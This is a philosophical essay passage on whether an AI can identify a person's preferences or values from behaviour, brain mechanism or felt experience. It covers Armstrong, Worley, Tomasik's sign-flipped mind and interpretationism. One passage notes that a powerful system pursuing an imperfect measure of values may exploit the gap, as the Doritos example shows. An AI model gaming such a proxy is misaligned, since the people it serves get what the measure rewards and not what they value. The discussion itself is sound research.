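| Level of access | What the observer knows about Ana |
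| --- | --- |
| Black box | What she would do in every situation |
| White box | The process inside her that produces those actions |
| Structured white box | What each part of that process is, such as a belief, a preference or a mechanism for selecting actions |

The black box corresponds to the second row of the yardstick and the white box to the third. Going from the white box to the structured one requires labels, which the diagram doesn't include. Similarly, if someone replaced every meaningful name in a robot's source code with random letters, a programmer could see that one module sends numbers to another, but not that the numbers stand for what the robot wants.

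Armstrong points out that several sets of labels can fit the same diagram. If two modules both receive information and both feed into a third that selects actions, an observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any arrows. An observer could also shrink both modules to relays and count everything else as part of action selection. Favoring simple explanations helps an engineer guess the wiring from the behavior, but Armstrong argues that it doesn't help assign the labels.

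Saying more about what a preference is does help. We expect people's preferences, for instance, to change more slowly than their beliefs. If Ana reads that the shop is closed, the part of her brain that represents her beliefs should change at once, while the part that represents her preference for crisps should stay the same. We could also assume that shouting with a red face usually indicates anger, and that a sudden change in what someone cares about often goes with a personal crisis. Each assumption rules out some absurd labels. Armstrong leaves open whether a few of these assumptions would be enough to identify human preferences, or whether preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for even many examples to separate.

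The diagram may have no part that corresponds to "preference" at all. In an online discussion of Armstrong's levels, one reader suggested that onlookers might compute preferences from many features of an agent, though no part of the agent computes them. Ana may reach for the crisps because of her hunger, the sight of the bag, a memory of last night and a half-remembered plan from Sunday. Perhaps no part of her brain ranks crisps against fruit, even though the ranking is a good summary of what all the parts do together.

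Preferences could still be useful. Another reader gave the example of a hockey match where the teams switch ends for the second period. An observer who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal can use one description for both periods, while an observer who lists the players' movements has to start again. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting people and thought they might be a natural one, but he doubted that the most compact way to divide up an agent would be the one that best isolates its preferences.

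### Does valence lie beneath preferences?

Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, goes further and treats a preference as a regularity observers notice in a person's decisions, so it mostly comes after decisions instead of causing them. The exception Worley allows is that people can notice their own preferences and take them into account. For Worley, values are the inputs that determine a person's decisions, and Worley's best guess is that those inputs are valence, which the brain produces as it works to reduce errors in its predictions. If so, finding out what Ana values would be a problem for neuroscience.

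If this is right, builders who chose a preference-based target to avoid feelings will still have a target that depends on valence. Worley's interest in valence is practical. A powerful system that pursues an imperfect measure of what people value may exploit the gap between the measure and what they actually value, as happened when the pantry filled up with Doritos. Measuring the source of people's decisions might narrow that gap.

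Two AI safety researchers were unconvinced. Charlie Steiner accepted that the brain plausibly rates most decisions and predictions on a single scale, valence, but denied that people therefore value valence itself. When people talk about values, they mean things like preferences, tastes and intentions, and Steiner wanted an AI to learn about those. For example, even if a surge of valence in Ana's brain makes her go to the residents' meeting, she cares about keeping her promise to attend, not about the surge. Worley later agreed that neuroscience would not be enough and that the higher level matters too.

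Rohin Shah objected that modeling the source of something can be harder than modeling the thing itself. For example, it is easier to predict what people will do by studying people than by studying evolution, which produced them. Shah also doubted that builders need a theory of values at all, since friends can be good to each other while thoroughly confused about what values are. Worley replied that a friend with far greater powers might do a lot of harm by being only slightly wrong.

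Berridge's evidence that wanting and liking are partly separate also counts against a single currency. It seems a mistake to call the signal that drove rats toward an electrified rod pleasure. If "valence" means whatever drives decisions, Worley's proposal may be nearly true by definition, but the builders would still have to ask how valence in that sense relates to the pleasantness of an experience.

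### A mind with a crossed wire

In his most extreme case, Tomasik imagines an artificial mind whose emotional center sends a signal to its motivational center, but the sign of the signal flips on the way. Suppose the emotional center rates a ripe peach at +5 and a burn from a hot pan at −5. The motivational center receives −5 for the peach and +5 for the burn, so the mind pushes the peach away and grabs the pan. If the motivational center also controls speech, the mind asks for the pan.

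| Source | What it indicates | What would follow for a system that relied on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior | The mind wants to be burned | Hand it the pan |
| Mechanism | A signal of −5 becomes +5 before it reaches action | Decide which of the two signals counts as the preference |
| Felt quality | Agony, if the feeling goes with the first signal; pleasure, if it goes with the second | Take the pan away in the first case, or hand it over in the second |

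Response times would only strengthen the misleading evidence, because a gap of 10 between the peach and the pan leads to a very quick choice. Examining the mechanism would be more useful. Ana's twin had a brain identical to hers, but this mind is physically unusual, and an engineer could find the crossed wire. It is a real machine that works like the perverse chooser in Armstrong and Mindermann's rival reading, and the minus sign in its planner can be inspected.

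But a minus sign in a circuit doesn't mean "bad". A designer could build a healthy mind whose sensors used negative numbers for good things and whose motivational center flipped the sign back. The engineer needs more evidence about what the sensors' signal does before calling it "suffering". If the signal only passes along a number, the mind may like hot pans, but the label is a good one if the signal also disturbs the mind's sleep, raises its stress and makes it cower.

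Tomasik thinks we should mostly go by what the emotional center registers, so the suffering should stop. He compares the mind's behavior to the result of a rigged election, which misrepresents how the voters felt. A preference-based target can lead to the same conclusion only if we locate the preference in the emotional center and ignore what the mind asks for. As Tomasik acknowledges, the target then looks a lot like a hedonic one.

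Tomasik is wary of applying the same reasoning to people. Suppose the activity in most of someone's neurons supports accepting a kick in the knee in exchange for a day at an amusement park, but the person refuses. His intuition is that nobody should force the trade on them. Outsiders who claim to read a person's preferences from their neurons may know less about those preferences than the person does, and the power to overrule people would invite abuse. If Ana says no to a peach, her system shouldn't serve her one because a brain scan suggested she wanted it. The crossed wire is a special case because an engineer could identify a specific fault, which is seldom possible with human brains.

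### No fact, or a fact nobody can find

Suppose the builders know everything about Ana's brain and still can't say whether she really prefers crisps. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, would say there is nothing left to know. They hold that for someone to have a belief or desire is for their life to make the most sense when an interpreter attributes it to them. Donald Davidson argued that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what someone believes. If two interpretations fit equally well, they may just describe the same facts differently, as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature.

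David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man, Karl, determine what he believes and wants. He thought an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that make Karl's actions reasonable and that someone with Karl's history could be expected to have. Lewis refused to believe that two very different interpretations could satisfy all such requirements perfectly. But he accepted that sometimes no interpretation does, and that several compromises may then be equally good. Ana seems to be such a case. We could treat her evenings as lapses or her Sundays as wishful thinking. If neither interpretation is better, there may be no fact about which snack she prefers.

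The comparison with temperature scales then fails because the two interpretations lead to different shopping lists. The builders can't discover which interpretation is right, but they can't misreport a hidden fact either. They can divide the shelf, ask Ana to choose a rule, or make a rule themselves and explain it to her. If Ana thinks the rule is unfair or foolish, she can argue with them about it using facts everyone can see.

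By contrast, a realist about experience thinks that when the mind with the crossed wire holds the hot pan, it either is in agony or isn't, even if no scan could ever tell. The builders could give it hot pans for years, with excellent reasons, and still be torturing it. Because there is a fact about whether the mind is in agony, it makes sense to give its being in agony a probability. If the chance is one in ten, a system can weigh that risk against whatever good the pan might do, just as Hawkins recommends considering pain relief for patients who may feel nothing. But where there is no fact about Ana's preference, it makes no sense to assign a probability to her really preferring crisps.

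Preferences and feelings can fall on the same side of this contrast. Dietrich and List treat preferences as real states that an observer could fail to detect. If genuine attraction is partly a feeling, as it may be on Heathwood's view, a realist will say there is a hidden fact about whether Ana is attracted to the crisps, as well as about whether she enjoys them.

Functionalists who identify feelings with their functions reject the contrast. They can admit that some facts about experience are still unknown, but they think a complete account of the brain would reveal them all. The mind with the crossed wire has some of the functions of pain, such as stress and disturbed sleep, but lacks others, such as avoidance. If these are all the facts, asking whether the pan really hurts it may be like asking whether Ana really prefers crisps. Two people who knew all the facts could still disagree about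 how to apply the word "pain" and how to treat the mind.

A realist will find this hard to accept, because a person with a burned hand seems to know that it hurts without anyone having to decide whether it does. The functionalist replies that the brain produces this certainty too, and that an ordinary burn has every function of pain, so nothing about it is left to decide. On this view, the unclear cases are the unusual ones, where some functions of pain are present and others are missing. The realist thinks that even in those cases, the mind holding the pan must either have some experience of holding it or have none.
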